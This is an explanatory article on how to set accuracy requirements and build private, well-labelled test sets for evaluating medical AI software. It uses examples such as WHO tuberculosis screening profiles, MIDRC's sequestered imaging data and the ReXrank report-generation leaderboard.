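Korevaar and colleagues illustrate their steps with a 2015 study of sore throats in children by Cohen and colleagues. About a third of sore throats come from streptococcus bacteria and need antibiotics, while the rest are viral. Cohen's group wanted to know whether a checklist of symptoms could identify the children who needed antibiotics without a laboratory test. They assumed that 35 of every 100 children had the bacterial infection. Experts had asked for a sensitivity of 80% to 90%, and at 85% about 30 of the 35 infected children would get antibiotics.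 Doctors were prescribing antibiotics to at least 60 of every 100 children, and the group wanted to reduce this to 40. That left ten prescriptions for the 65 children without the infection, so the checklist needed a specificity of about 85%.

No checklist passed. Five had a sensitivity or specificity below 85%. A sixth exceeded 85% on both, but its confidence bounds extended below the minimum. Cohen's group acknowledged that the study may have been too small to show that this checklist was good enough. Korevaar and colleagues calculate that if a checklist's true sensitivity were 92%, a study would need about 511 children, 179 of them infected, to have a good chance of confirming that its sensitivity was high enough.

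Setting separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity can rule out a test that most doctors would prefer. A checklist with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 99% would fail Cohen's requirement, while one with exactly 85% on both would meet it. Per 100 children, the failing checklist would miss 0.35 more infections but spare about nine uninfected children a course of antibiotics. The passing checklist is better only if a missed infection is at least 26 times as bad as a needless course. Researchers who set two minimums should therefore consider whether they would accept a test that falls just short of one and far exceeds the other.

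### Where the numbers come from

Cohen's group derived its specificity from a target for prescriptions. Other researchers have asked doctors what error rate they would accept. In one survey that Korevaar and colleagues cite, 67 of 84 paediatricians were willing to miss at most 5% of streptococcal infections, which means a sensitivity of at least 95%.

Existing practice can also supply the number. Doctors who rule out a blood clot in the lung without a scan commonly require that no more than 3% of the patients they clear develop a clot within three months. They chose 3% because that is how often clots turned up after a negative result from an older, invasive X-ray examination that doctors already trusted. Pepe and colleagues use the same logic for screening. If doctors consider a colonoscopy justified for people who test positive in an existing bowel cancer programme, then a new test should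 produce a group of positives with at least as high a probability of disease. This fixes the minimum ratio of sensitivity to false-alarm rate:

sensitivity/(1 − specificity) ≥ [t/(1 − t)] × [(1 − p)/p],

where p is the share of people tested who are ill. In the screening clinic, where p is 2% and t is 5%, the ratio has to be at least 2.6. The working program's ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

The effect of the treatment can also determine t. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. If a side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking only for people whose risk exceeds 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would drop to 5%. So a better treatment can make a requirement out of date even if the software and the patients stay the same.

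When a test result can lead to many different outcomes, researchers can model them. *Minimally acceptable criteria and required sample size for an accuracy study* applies the steps of Korevaar and colleagues to a prenatal test for sickle cell disease in England, and uses a decision tree to quantify the consequences of each right and wrong result.

### A worked requirement: screening for tuberculosis

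The World Health Organization (WHO) has published one of the most detailed requirements that medical software can aim to meet. It concerns tuberculosis, which went undetected in about 2.6 million of the people who developed it in 2023. Many infected people have no symptoms, so health workers need a cheap way to decide who should have a laboratory test. A *target product profile* sets out for manufacturers what a future product has to achieve. WHO issued its first for tuberculosis triage tests in 2014 and replaced it with *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025), which applies to any technology, including software that reads chest X-rays.

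WHO's experts wanted screening and confirmation together to detect at least 60% of the people with tuberculosis in the population, and at least 5% of the people sent for a confirmatory test to have the disease. The 5% matches the groups in which researchers have evaluated the confirmatory tests, so doctors can interpret the results as intended. Modellers then fixed either the sensitivity or the specificity of a hypothetical screening test and calculated what the other had to be. The minimum values for sensitivity and specificity are for populations in which 1% have tuberculosis, and the optimal values are for populations in which 0.25% do. At 0.1%, no hypothetical test with one or two screening steps met the aims.

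The modelling produced three kinds of acceptable test. The last two columns of the table apply the minimum values to 1,000 people, ten of whom have tuberculosis.

| Kind of test | Minimum sensitivity and specificity | Optimal sensitivity and specificity | People sent for confirmation | Of whom have tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accurate test | 90% and 80% | 95% and 95% | 207 | 9 |
| A sensitive test followed by a second screening test | 90% and 60% | 95% and 85% | about 125 | about 7 |
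| One highly specific test | 60% and 98% | 70% and 98% | 26 | 6 |

The minimum for the one accurate test is slightly looser than the 5% aim behind it. Nine in 207 is only 4.3%. To reach 5% in this population, a test with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 83%. A manufacturer could therefore meet the published minimum and still narrowly miss the aim.

The highly specific test misses four in ten people with tuberculosis, and because confirmatory testing is also imperfect, only half of all cases end in a diagnosis. WHO made an exception to its 60% aim because such a test could still help if it cost at most two US dollars and were simple enough to use in places that no screening programme reaches now. People there would otherwise get no test, so a sensitivity of 60% would be a large improvement.

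To reach agreement on the profile, WHO surveyed its expert group, requiring at least 80% support for each value, then held a month of public comment and a final meeting. It describes the criteria as "indicative rather than absolute" because a product's strength in one respect, such as a low price, may make up for a weakness in another.

In 2021, Zhi Zhen Qin and colleagues, who were independent researchers, reported on how five commercial chest X-ray products performed against the older profile, which set minimums of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. They ran the software on X-rays of about 24,000 people from screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five products did better than the local radiologists, but only two met the profile, with specificities of 74% and 73% at 90% sensitivity. Those specificities are below the 80% that WHO now asks of a single screening test, but above the 60%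 it asks of a screening test followed by a second test. The 80% minimum is higher than the old one because it is meant for communities where tuberculosis is much rarer than it was among the people in Dhaka, so false alarms make up a larger share of positive results.

WHO uses a different standard to recommend particular products. Its screening guidelines endorse CAD4TB, INSIGHT CXR and qXR in place of human readers, according to *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*. WHO (2024) explains in a draft specification for manufacturers that it based the recommendation on evidence that such software performs comparably to a human reader. More recently, WHO endorsed Genki, and *Bridging the analog divide* reports that it outperformed readers from the area where the evaluation took place, even on photographs of printed X-ray films. A product can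 match local readers and fail the profile, as three of the five did in Dhaka. The profile is more informative for a district with no radiologist, where the comparison with one may not matter.

The meaning of a sensitivity figure also depends on the reference standard. WHO wants screening tests compared with laboratory detection of the bacteria wherever possible. *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) first evaluated a Chinese product on images that a panel of experts had labelled. A sensitivity of 90% against such labels means that the software flagged 90% of the X-rays the experts considered suspicious, which is weaker evidence than finding 90% of the people with the infection.

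### Outlines, reports and free-text answers

Many systems produce something other than a yes or no. Segmentation programs, for example, draw outlines, which organisers usually judge by the Dice score. Mendrik and Aylward call this score an incomplete measure of quality because it measures only overlap. Suppose a program outlines a spherical tumour and draws the edge 1 mm too far out all round. The Dice score is 0.86 if the tumour's radius is 10 mm and 0.95 if it is 30 mm. A requirement of 0.9 would reject the small tumour's outline and accept the large one's, although the radiotherapist would see the same error in both.

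The opposite can also happen. Suppose the program outlines the large sphere perfectly except for a spike 4 mm wide that extends 20 mm into a neighbouring organ. The Dice score is still above 0.998, but the *Hausdorff distance*, which is the greatest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other, is 20 mm. If the radiotherapist irradiates everything inside the outline, the Hausdorff distance is the relevant metric.

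The best-known general method for choosing metrics is *Metrics Reloaded*, a framework that Lena Maier-Hein, Annika Reinke and a large group of experts published in 2024. Its users first write down a "fingerprint" of the problem, which records details such as whether the structures are small, whether their boundaries matter especially, whether some errors are worse than others, and how reliable the reference answers are. They then follow decision trees from the fingerprint to suitable metrics. For segmentation, these are usually one metric for overlap and one for the boundary. The framework helps a team avoid a metric that can't detect the errors it cares about, but the team still has to decide what value is good enough.

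One way to make that decision is to turn the outline back into a yes-or-no result for each patient. If a radiotherapy department adds a 5 mm safety margin around every tumour, it can count an outline as acceptable when no part of the true edge lies more than 5 mm outside it. The department might then require more than 90% of outlines to be acceptable. With 100 patients and a 5% risk of a false pass, the pass mark is 96 acceptable outlines, calculated in the same way as the hospital's 45 cancers out of 50.

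A program that drafts radiology reports can omit a finding, invent one, put it in the wrong place or misjudge its severity, and each of these errors can be trivial or dangerous. Some scoring schemes give every error points and add them up, so a dozen clumsy phrases can count as much as one overlooked tumour. It is safer to ask doctors to mark the errors that would change a patient's treatment and to set a separate limit for those. If the limit is 2% of reports, a test on 149 reports can show with 95% confidence that a program meets it only if the doctors find no such errors, because a program with a 2% error rate would produce 149 reports without one about 5% of the time.

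Free-text answers from language models raise the same problem in a harder form, because two good answers to a patient's question may share few words. One solution is a *rubric*, a list of things that a good answer should contain or avoid, with points for each. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics written by doctors, and another language model checks which items an answer satisfies. But a rubric total has the same weakness as an error total. An answer about chest pain might score nine out of ten for its clear explanation and sympathetic tone, and lose only one point for failing to tell the patient to call an ambulance. Organisers can prevent this by making a few items compulsory. They would also have to test the grading model against doctors, because its mistakes become part of the score.

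### From a score to its consequences for patients

A threshold on a score is meaningful only if somebody knows what the score implies for patients. Mendrik and Aylward distinguish practical from statistical significance and describe two ways to measure practical significance.

A *scoring-guide scale* assigns a clinical consequence to each range of scores. One example is radiotherapy software that aligns scans taken on different days. Experts or past patient records could link the size of an alignment error to the probability that the tumour comes back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors of 1 mm, 4 mm and 8 mm correspond to recurrence rates of 10%, 12% and 40%. Method X makes these errors in 80%, 10% and 10% of patients, and method Y makes them in 60%, 39% and 1%.

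| | Average error | Expected recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Method X | 2.0 mm | 13.2% |
| Method Y | 2.2 mm | 11.1% |

X would win a leaderboard that ranked methods by average error, but more of its patients would have a recurrence. The scale also makes the requirement easier to discuss, since doctors can judge the importance of two extra recurrences per 100 patients more easily than that of a tenth of a millimetre. However, the scale is only as reliable as the link between error and outcome, which can take years of patient follow-up to establish.

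A *meaningful reference group comparison* needs no such link. The organisers have groups of people do the same task, then report which level the program reached, such as novice, intermediate or expert. This result is easy to understand, but its value depends on how well the group performs. If the experts miss a third of the cases, a program can reach expert level and miss a third as well.

Almost nobody has established a link between the scores of language models in medicine and real-world consequences. In *Beyond the Leaderboard: Rethinking Medical Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from 2018 to mid-2025. Only one presented empirical evidence on whether its scores correspond to performance in real clinical work, and that evidence was preliminary. About half discussed the connection in theory, and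 45% did not address it. More than a third measured a single quality, usually accuracy. A language model scored the benchmarks first, and researchers then checked every score. Because the review used only public documents, it may have missed unpublished validation work, though a few missed cases would not change the overall finding.

Developers often build these benchmarks from exam questions, which are easy to collect. In the Science News article *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that exams don't predict even a human doctor's actual performance. The article cites a review in which only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data. Few studies tested the tasks hospitals want the models to do, such as summarising conversations or writing prescriptions.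 A hospital that required a score of 90% on a medical exam would therefore have no basis for that threshold. Raji suggests starting instead with interviews of the people who do the work and the requests they make during pilot use.

### Are all thresholds arbitrary?

The final number is arguably still somebody's opinion. The surveyed paediatricians wanted a test that missed at most 5% of streptococcal infections, while Cohen's group accepted 15%, and both could give reasons. WHO's experts needed 80% agreement, and a different group of experts might have agreed on something else. A threshold of 85% sensitivity would also pass a program with 85.1% and fail one with 84.9%, though the two are almost equally fit for use.

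Somebody still has to set a threshold eventually. Vickers and colleagues point out that if a program reports a risk of 40% and nobody knows whether that is high or low, nobody can use the program. The default choices are rarely sensible. A team that picks the cut-off with the highest accuracy has set t at 50%. Another common method is to pick the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which sets t equal to the share of people who are ill. In the screening clinic, this would treat a missed illness as exactly 49 times as bad as a false alarm, only because 49 healthy people come in for every ill one.

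Researchers can also test a range of thresholds instead of a single one. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* fixes a range of 5% to 30% for software that decides which breast cell samples need an expert's review. At 5%, a missed cancer is about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary review, and at 30% it is 2.3 times as bad. If a program has the highest net benefit across the whole range, doctors who disagree about the threshold can still agree to use it. To show this, a yes-or-no program only has to beat flagging nobody at the top of the range and flagging everybody at the bottom. The working program in the screening clinic would pass for a range of 2% to 10% but fail for one of 5% to 30%. In the second case, its value depends on which threshold people prefer, and they disagree about that.

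The researchers have to choose the range before they see the results. Vickers and colleagues describe papers that instead find the thresholds at which a model looks good and then advise patients to adopt them. Korevaar and colleagues cite an analysis of 126 studies of diagnostic tests, of which only 12% tested a hypothesis related to their aims and at most 11% justified their sample size. Without a requirement fixed in advance, authors can describe almost any sensitivity as promising. Publishing a threshold early prevents this, even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Korevaar and colleagues stress that a test that fails to meet the threshold isn't necessarily useless, because the threshold may have been too strict or the test may be better suited to another role.

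Vickers and colleagues more radically question the hypothesis test itself. In classical decision theory, one should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not its lead is statistically significant. Someone who wants to get home quickly should take a bus that has averaged 30 minutes over one that has averaged 35, even if the difference could be luck. By this logic, a hospital should adopt any program with a higher estimated net benefit than its current practice.

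But the passenger can easily change buses tomorrow. A hospital that lets software replace a reader has to buy it, retrain staff and rearrange its work, and it may take years to notice that the software misses cancers. It is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before a change that is hard to undo, and the tolerated risk of a false pass specifies how much stronger. The two approaches are also compatible, since *Decision curve analysis* provides confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for net benefit. Once several programs have met the requirement, and they cost about the same, the hospital can choose as the passenger does, taking the one with the highest net benefit without waiting for a significant difference between them.

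## Building a private test set that can support a verdict

The hospital's pass mark of 45 cancers out of 50 is valid only if the 50 women are a random sample and all really have cancer. To build and use such a test set, an organiser has to define who the system is for, sample from those people, establish the right answer for each case, check the answers, keep the set private, and run the systems on it. A mistake at any of these steps can bias the result, and adding more cases of the same kind doesn't remove the bias.

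### Choosing the patients

The definition of the target population should be precise enough that two people searching the hospital's records would pick out the same patients. In the mammography example, it might be every woman aged 50 to 74 who attends routine screening at the hospital, except those already under treatment for breast cancer. "Women who have mammograms" is too broad, because it includes women who came in after finding a lump. The definition should also include the difficult cases the system will have to handle, such as blurred images and women with breast implants.

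The organiser then lists every examination that fits the definition and uses a random number generator to choose among them. At the cancer rate in the Kaiser data, a simple random sample would need about 4,500 women to include 50 with cancer. A stratified sample can be much smaller. For example, the organiser could randomly draw 50 women from those with cancer and 500 from those without. Sensitivity and specificity are still correct, because each is a share within one group. But one woman in 11 in this sample has cancer, instead of one in 90, so the organiser has to use the true rate to recalculate the share of alarms that are real.

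Most organisers instead use a *convenience sample*, meaning whatever cases they can get. If a hospital has plenty of scans of ill patients but takes its healthy ones from a public collection, a program could score almost perfectly by recognising which scanner took each image. Mendrik and Aylward cite a study in which a neural network did learn to tell which of twelve large image databases a picture came from. In an interview for *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Borfitz, 2026), MIT researcher Leo Anthony Celi argues that medical models learn how hospitals collect data, from whom and with which devices, and not about the disease.

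A sample from a single source can still have the wrong mix of patients. Suppose a program finds 98% of large tumours and 70% of small ones. If 80% of the tumours in the test set are large, its sensitivity is 92%. If only 30% of the tumours at the screening clinic are large, its sensitivity falls to 78%, and it fails the 80% requirement that it seemed to meet. Physicians call this *spectrum bias*, and they have found it in tests as simple as the paper strip that detects urinary infections. The choice of healthy patients matters too, because a tuberculosis program that can tell severely ill patients from healthy students may still raise false alarms on old pneumonia scars. Conversely, if organisers deliberately collect difficult cases, a program that is fit for ordinary patients may fail.

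### Sampling from a large repository

Few hospitals can assemble a good sample alone, so some groups build a shared repository and hold part of it back. The best-documented example is the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), which three US professional societies for radiology and medical physics set up in 2020 to collect images of COVID-19 patients. It publishes about 80% of its studies (a study is one examination with its images) and *sequesters* the other 20%, never releasing them and using them only to evaluate programs. MIDRC had taken in 567,397 studies by February 2025, according to Kinahan's *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness*.

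*Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (2023) describes how MIDRC divides each new batch of images between a part available for training and a part sequestered for testing. If a patient already has images in one part, new images of that patient go to the same part, so that a program isn't tested on a patient whose scans it trained on. MIDRC then groups the remaining patients by hospital, type of image, COVID status, race, age, sex and ethnicity, and randomly assigns about 20% of each group to the sequestered part.

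The researchers tested this on 5,000 patients, splitting them 2,000 times with the stratified method and 2,000 times at random. Stratification kept the two parts more alike for nearly every characteristic, but it did no better than random splitting for very small groups, such as the 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients. The six characteristics had 9,072 possible combinations, so many combinations contained only one patient or none.

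The split makes the sequestered part resemble the public part, but it doesn't make either resemble the country, because MIDRC holds only the images that hospitals choose to send. To test a program for a particular use, MIDRC therefore draws a smaller sample to match that use. Baughan, Whitney and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Task-Based Sampling of Patient Data for Rigorous Machine Learning/AI Performance Assessment*. The user specifies a target population and the largest acceptable deviation in any category, and the algorithm selects patients to fit. From more than 4,000 patients, it selected a group of 542 that matched an approximate national profile to within 5%, or 870 with a tolerance of 10%.

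Matching shrinks the sample because the scarcest group limits its size. If people over 80 make up 10% of the target population and the repository has only 60 of them, an exact match can include at most 600 patients, no matter how many younger patients the repository has. An organiser therefore has to balance the closeness of the match against the power of the test.

The algorithm can match only the characteristics it is given, and their target proportions have to come from the right population. MIDRC ran a competition to score the severity of COVID-19 on portable chest X-rays, which Armato, Drukker and colleagues (2025) report in *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge*. The organisers matched their test patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity to all the COVID-19 cases in US national statistics. But most people who caught COVID-19 never had a portable X-ray, and those who did were probably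 older and sicker, so patients who have these X-rays would be a better target for software that reads them. The organisers also set no criteria for hospital location or equipment make.

### Establishing the right answers

A biopsy is the best reference standard for cancer. But doctors biopsy only people they already suspect of having cancer, so the people they judged healthy have no biopsy result.

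Suppose 100 of 10,000 women have cancer. Radiologists sent 80 of the 100 for a biopsy and missed the other 20, whom the records list as healthy. Two programs each find 80 of the 100 cancers, but not the same 80.

| | Found among the 80 with a biopsy | Found among the 20 without | True sensitivity | Sensitivity according to the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 70 | 10 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Program B | 60 | 20 | 80% | 75% |

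Program A looks better because it misses cancers in the same women as the radiologists. Program B would be more useful alongside them because it finds all 20 cancers they missed, but the records list those 20 as false alarms. Statisticians call this *verification bias*. If the requirement is a sensitivity above 80%, A is likely to pass and B to fail, though neither program's true sensitivity exceeds 80%.

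Organisers can't ethically biopsy thousands of apparently healthy women, but they can follow everyone up for a year or more and see who develops cancer. A longer follow-up catches more of the missed tumours, but it also counts some that had not yet formed at the time of the scan. Organisers can also offer a more sensitive examination, such as an MRI scan, to a random tenth of the women whom nobody suspected of having cancer, and count each cancer found as ten. The estimate is unbiased if the women accept and the MRI is reliable, but it is rough because this sample would include only about two of the 20 missed cancers.

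Leaving out everyone without a definite answer changes the population being tested. The organisers of an earlier MIDRC competition on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays included only patients who had had a laboratory test within the two days before the X-ray. That gave them reliable answers, but patients whom doctors test so promptly may differ from the others, for example by having more obvious symptoms, and a program might do worse on the rest.

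Many tasks have no laboratory test, so the reference standard is the opinion of experts, who disagree. In the severity competition, radiologists judged how much of each lung the disease affected and how dense the affected area looked. A formula turned these judgements into a score from 0 to 24. Twenty-two radiologists took part, after each qualified on ten practice cases. Three of them read each of the 814 test X-rays, and the organisers used the median of their judgements as the reference standard.

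Armato and colleagues measured agreement using the quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large differences more than small ones. Agreement between the three sets of readings ranged from 0.68 to 0.74, and the best program's agreement with the median was 0.885. These figures don't show that the program was better than the radiologists, because the organisers compared the program with the median of three readings, which is steadier than the single readings they compared the radiologists with. A fairer comparison would measure each radiologist against the median of several others.

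Using several readers reduces errors only if the readers err independently. If each of three readers is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 97.2% of the time:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

When a tumour is barely visible, though, all three readers are likely to miss it, and a program that also misses it is scored as correct.

### Checking the labels

The answer attached to each case is its *label*, and some labels will be wrong because of typing errors, mixed-up records or misread reports. People may cite a simulation by Mendrik and Aylward as evidence of how much wrong labels matter. It uses two invented populations of patients who differ in a single measurement. Each population is a blend of three bell curves, and the two overlap a little, so a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of one population correctly flags 93% of the other.

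Each of 200 runs used 200 training cases and 200 test cases drawn at random. The cut-off was set to flag 10% of the healthy training cases, and its performance was then measured on the test cases. The variation between runs was used to calculate the smallest difference between two classifiers that a study could reliably detect, with α = 0.01 and 95% power. With clean data, 200 cases were enough to detect a difference of 0.04. About 500 were needed when 2% of the training cases were mislabelled, and more than 700 when 2% noise was added to the training cases.

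A few wrong labels in the training data can therefore do a lot of harm, at least in this toy problem. One likely reason is that only a few cases determine the cut-off. If the training set has 100 people labelled healthy, the ten with the highest measurements set the cut-off, and two of those ten could be ill people who were mislabelled.

The simulation doesn't show what happens when only the test labels are wrong. Mendrik and Aylward describe the 2% as errors in training cases, but they also drew test cases from the altered populations, so the effects of training and test errors are hard to separate. The simulation therefore doesn't establish that an organiser with 2% wrong labels in a test set can make up for them by collecting two and a half times as many cases.

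Wrong test labels do a different kind of damage. Suppose a program has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 2% of the test labels, chosen at random, are reversed.

| Share of test cases that are ill | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| 10% | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| 1% | 36.5% | 90.0% |

The last row is so bad because healthy people far outnumber ill ones. In a test set of 10,000 people with 100 ill, 198 healthy people are wrongly labelled "ill", compared with 98 ill people who are labelled correctly. The program rightly doesn't flag most of those 198, but these count as missed cases. A larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number, 36.5%. Even in the half-and-half set, with 50 cases labelled as cancer and a pass mark of 45, the label errors cut this program's chance of passing from about 62% to 47%.

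This takes little work to fix when the disease is rare. The organiser can ask experts to recheck all 296 people labelled ill, which removes the 198 mistakes and brings the measured sensitivity back to 90%. These errors are more likely when software extracts the labels from written reports than when "ill" requires a positive biopsy.

Organisers sometimes recheck only the cases where a program disagrees with the label. Mendrik and Aylward mention having experts recheck the best programs' false alarms. This can find real mistakes in the labels, but if the organisers correct only those, the programs' scores can go up and never down. Experts should also recheck a random sample of the cases where program and label agree, without knowing which group each case comes from.

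### Locking the set

Once the labels are final, the organiser fixes the list of cases, the scoring code and the rules for exclusions, and nobody changes them after seeing a result. The rules should cover problems such as a program crashing on a case. In the severity competition, radiologists removed 11 of 1,278 candidate X-rays because of poor quality. That is too few to matter much, but if an organiser removed 10% of the images and the software had to read such images in the hospital, the test would be easier than clinical use.

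The answers to a private test set can leak even if nobody steals the data. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, review more than a decade of accidents on Kaggle, a platform for AI competitions. In a contest to find artificial radio signals, the organisers had processed the files in order of their answers, so competitors could work out the answers from the timestamps. In another, on earthquakes, a research paper had already described the hidden data, and a few teams used it. In medical images, clues to the answer have included the model of the scanner and circles that doctors had drawn around suspicious moles.

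The most secure test set is one collected after developers submit their final programs, because they can't have trained on those cases. Kaggle has run competitions this way. A hospital could do the same by accepting a program in January and testing it on the women who attend over the following year. The drawback is the delay, since the hospital also has to wait for biopsies and follow-up, and the developer may have replaced the program by then.

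### Running systems without releasing the cases

Organisers can test a program by sending out the test images without the answers and asking for predictions, or by asking for the program and running it on their own computers.

Asking for predictions is simpler, and any team with an internet connection can take part. But the teams then have the images, so they can ask a radiologist to read them, adjust the program until its answers look sensible, or correct individual answers by hand, and the organiser would have no way to tell. This is a serious weakness in a test meant to decide whether software is fit for patients.

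If teams submit programs, they usually send a *container*, a package with the program and everything it needs to run. The organiser runs it on a computer with no internet connection, so the program can't send the cases out. The organiser can also measure how long the program takes, and run the same version again on new patients a year later. This costs more because the organiser needs powerful computers. Companies may also not want to hand over their software, and a program that worked on the developer's computers may crash in the container. MIDRC let teams practise on 12 cases first. More than 60 teams registered, and nine submitted final code (MIDRC, 2023).

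MIDRC offers a similar service to companies. As Kinahan describes it, a developer with a finished program for a specific task and patient group submits a request. MIDRC draws a matching sample from the sequestered studies, runs the program in an isolated environment, and reports the result to the developer and the FDA. In another arrangement, organisers send the program to several hospitals, each of which runs it on its own records and returns only the scores. Because patient records never leave the hospital, the test can include hospitals that would refuse to share images. However, the organisers have to rely on each hospital to apply the same definitions and label its cases equally well.

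None of this works for models that run only on their makers' servers, as many of the best-known language models do. Users can reach them only through an *API*, which sends each question to the company's computers and returns the answer. To test such a model, the organiser has to send the company the test cases, which it could store and, deliberately or by accident, use to train a later model.

Sculley and colleagues, who work or worked at Kaggle, propose a strict rule that a test counts as leaked as soon as somebody has put it online or "sent [it] over the wire" to a model. Many companies offer settings that prevent them from storing users' questions, but the organiser still has to trust that the company won't change its policy and that everybody who handles the data follows it without error.

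An organiser who follows the strict rule can test every model at the same time and then retire the cases, but this is rarely practical when each label required a biopsy and a year of follow-up. A better option is for the company to install its model on a neutral computer, as makers of ordinary medical software can. If the company refuses, the next best option is a contract that forbids it to store the cases, and the organiser should also keep some cases that no outside model has ever received. The contract should name the exact model version, because the company can change what runs on its servers at any time.

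### ReXrank's private chest X-rays

ReXrank, a public leaderboard for programs that write chest X-ray reports, is an example of these choices in practice. A Harvard Medical School laboratory launched it in 2024 (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, *ReXrank*, 2024). It uses three public test sets and a private one, ReXGradient, supplied by the medical data company Gradient Health. ReXGradient has 10,000 studies of 7,004 patients from 67 US sites.

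The organisers first tested 16 models. They ran 15 of them from publicly available files, without sending the X-rays anywhere. The sixteenth, which the leaderboard lists as GPT-4V, was available only through OpenAI's API, so the organisers had to send the private images to OpenAI. They probably also sent the radiologists' reports that serve as reference answers, because one of ReXrank's eight metrics uses GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to list the corrections that would turn a program's report into the radiologist's.

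The private set is large enough to rank models precisely. The top model, MedVersa, scored 1.01 on the main metric and the runner-up 0.96, each with a margin of error of 0.01. But ReXrank can't support a verdict about clinical use, and its organisers set no pass mark. Zhang and colleagues give no rule for choosing the sites or patients. The reference standard is the report a radiologist wrote at the time, not a biopsy or a panel's opinion. The main metric measures how closely a program's report resembles the radiologist's, and nobody can say what a score of 1.01 means for a patient.

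The style of the reference reports can also affect the score. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of a commercial model, finds that many ReXGradient reports have a structured format with extra sections, which prevents one automatic metric from matching findings properly. It concludes that no automatic metric yet fully captures the quality of a report.

In 2025 the same laboratory released *ReXGradient-160K* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of 160,000 studies from the same supplier, of which 140,000 are for training. Developers now train systems on it and then submit them to the private test. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) describes one such system. This is legitimate, and training data should resemble the target population. But the private score now measures how well a system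 does on X-rays from the same supplier as its training data. A hospital outside that network should expect a lower score.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

One reason to keep a test set secret is that a model can memorise a published one. Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early example in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones of similar difficulty, which suggests that it had seen the older ones in training. A medical model trained on much of the internet could likewise memorise published X-rays and their reports. Secrecy also gives developers a reason to build a system that works on all cases, since that is the best way to raise their score when they don't know which ones will come up.

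Outsiders can't check a secret test set, which is the argument against secrecy. In the radio-signal competition, outsiders found the timestamps because they had the files. If 2% of the labels in a secret set are wrong, no outsider will notice. Researchers also can't study which patients a system fails on, and they have to take the organiser's word that the favoured system didn't have early access to the test.

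ReXrank is an example of the last problem. DOTmed's *First public benchmark for AI radiology report generation launched by Rajpurkar Lab* (2024) reports that the top-ranked model, MedVersa, came from the laboratory that runs the leaderboard. Two founders of the company that supplied the private data also co-wrote the ReXrank paper. There is no sign of cheating. The paper discloses the founders' interest and lists a public collection, not ReXGradient, as MedVersa's training data for writing reports. MedVersa also led on two of the three public test sets, where anyone can check the result, but a sceptic would have had no way to check its ranking from the private set alone.

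MIDRC avoids this by rule. People who helped organise a competition, saw its test data early or labelled its test cases may not compete in it, and neither may their direct reports. The rule is easy to copy, and a test that decides whether hospitals may use a product should have a similar one. Independence is harder to arrange if the organiser's business depends on the companies it tests. Truong and colleagues point to Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards for language models and also sells training data to AI developers. Its customers could benefit if the data they buy resembles the test, even if nobody intends it. Kaggle has a similar problem because its owner, Google, makes AI models.

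Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. The design is the statement of what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They follow the example of the SAT, the US college admission exam, whose current questions the College Board keeps secret while publishing detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

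Advocates of full openness argue that any hidden part of a test favours people with privileged access, and that organisers should deal with memorisation by constantly adding new questions. Advocates of full secrecy think that modern models can memorise almost anything, so an honest score matters more than letting outsiders reproduce it. Sculley and colleagues also put an honest score first, but they would have organisers repeat the procedure with new cases instead of keeping one fixed test secret forever.

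The Stanford proposal is mostly right for a medical test but keeps too much secret. Truong and colleagues would hide scoring thresholds because developers can exploit a known formula. That makes sense for a leaderboard that blends many metrics, but less sense for a deployment requirement. If developers know the minimum sensitivity and specificity that a program must exceed on a random sample of unseen patients, they can exploit this only by building a program that exceeds them. Hospitals and patients also need to know what a product had to achieve. The organiser should therefore publish the target population, the sampling method, the reference standard, the metric and the pass mark, and hide only the cases and their labels.

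Medical organisers usually can't publish their cases because of privacy, but they can let an independent group inspect a random sample of the labels under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate. Where privacy rules allow, they can also release a random half of the test set so that outsiders can check it for mistakes, as one leaderboard for language models already does. If a system scores 95% on the public half and 80% on the private half, it was probably trained on the public half.

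## Testing one system against a fixed requirement

Once a hospital has a requirement and a private test set, it must decide how many test cases a system has to get right. In the mammography example, the pass mark was 45 cancers out of 50. The same calculation works for any requirement and number of cases. Its best-known use is in a 2018 trial of software that detects eye disease in people with diabetes. Several later studies have copied that trial's numbers, some incorrectly.

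### Calculating the pass mark

The null hypothesis is that the system's true sensitivity is no higher than the required minimum, p₀. The organiser only needs to calculate how often a system with sensitivity exactly p₀ would pass, because any worse system would pass less often.

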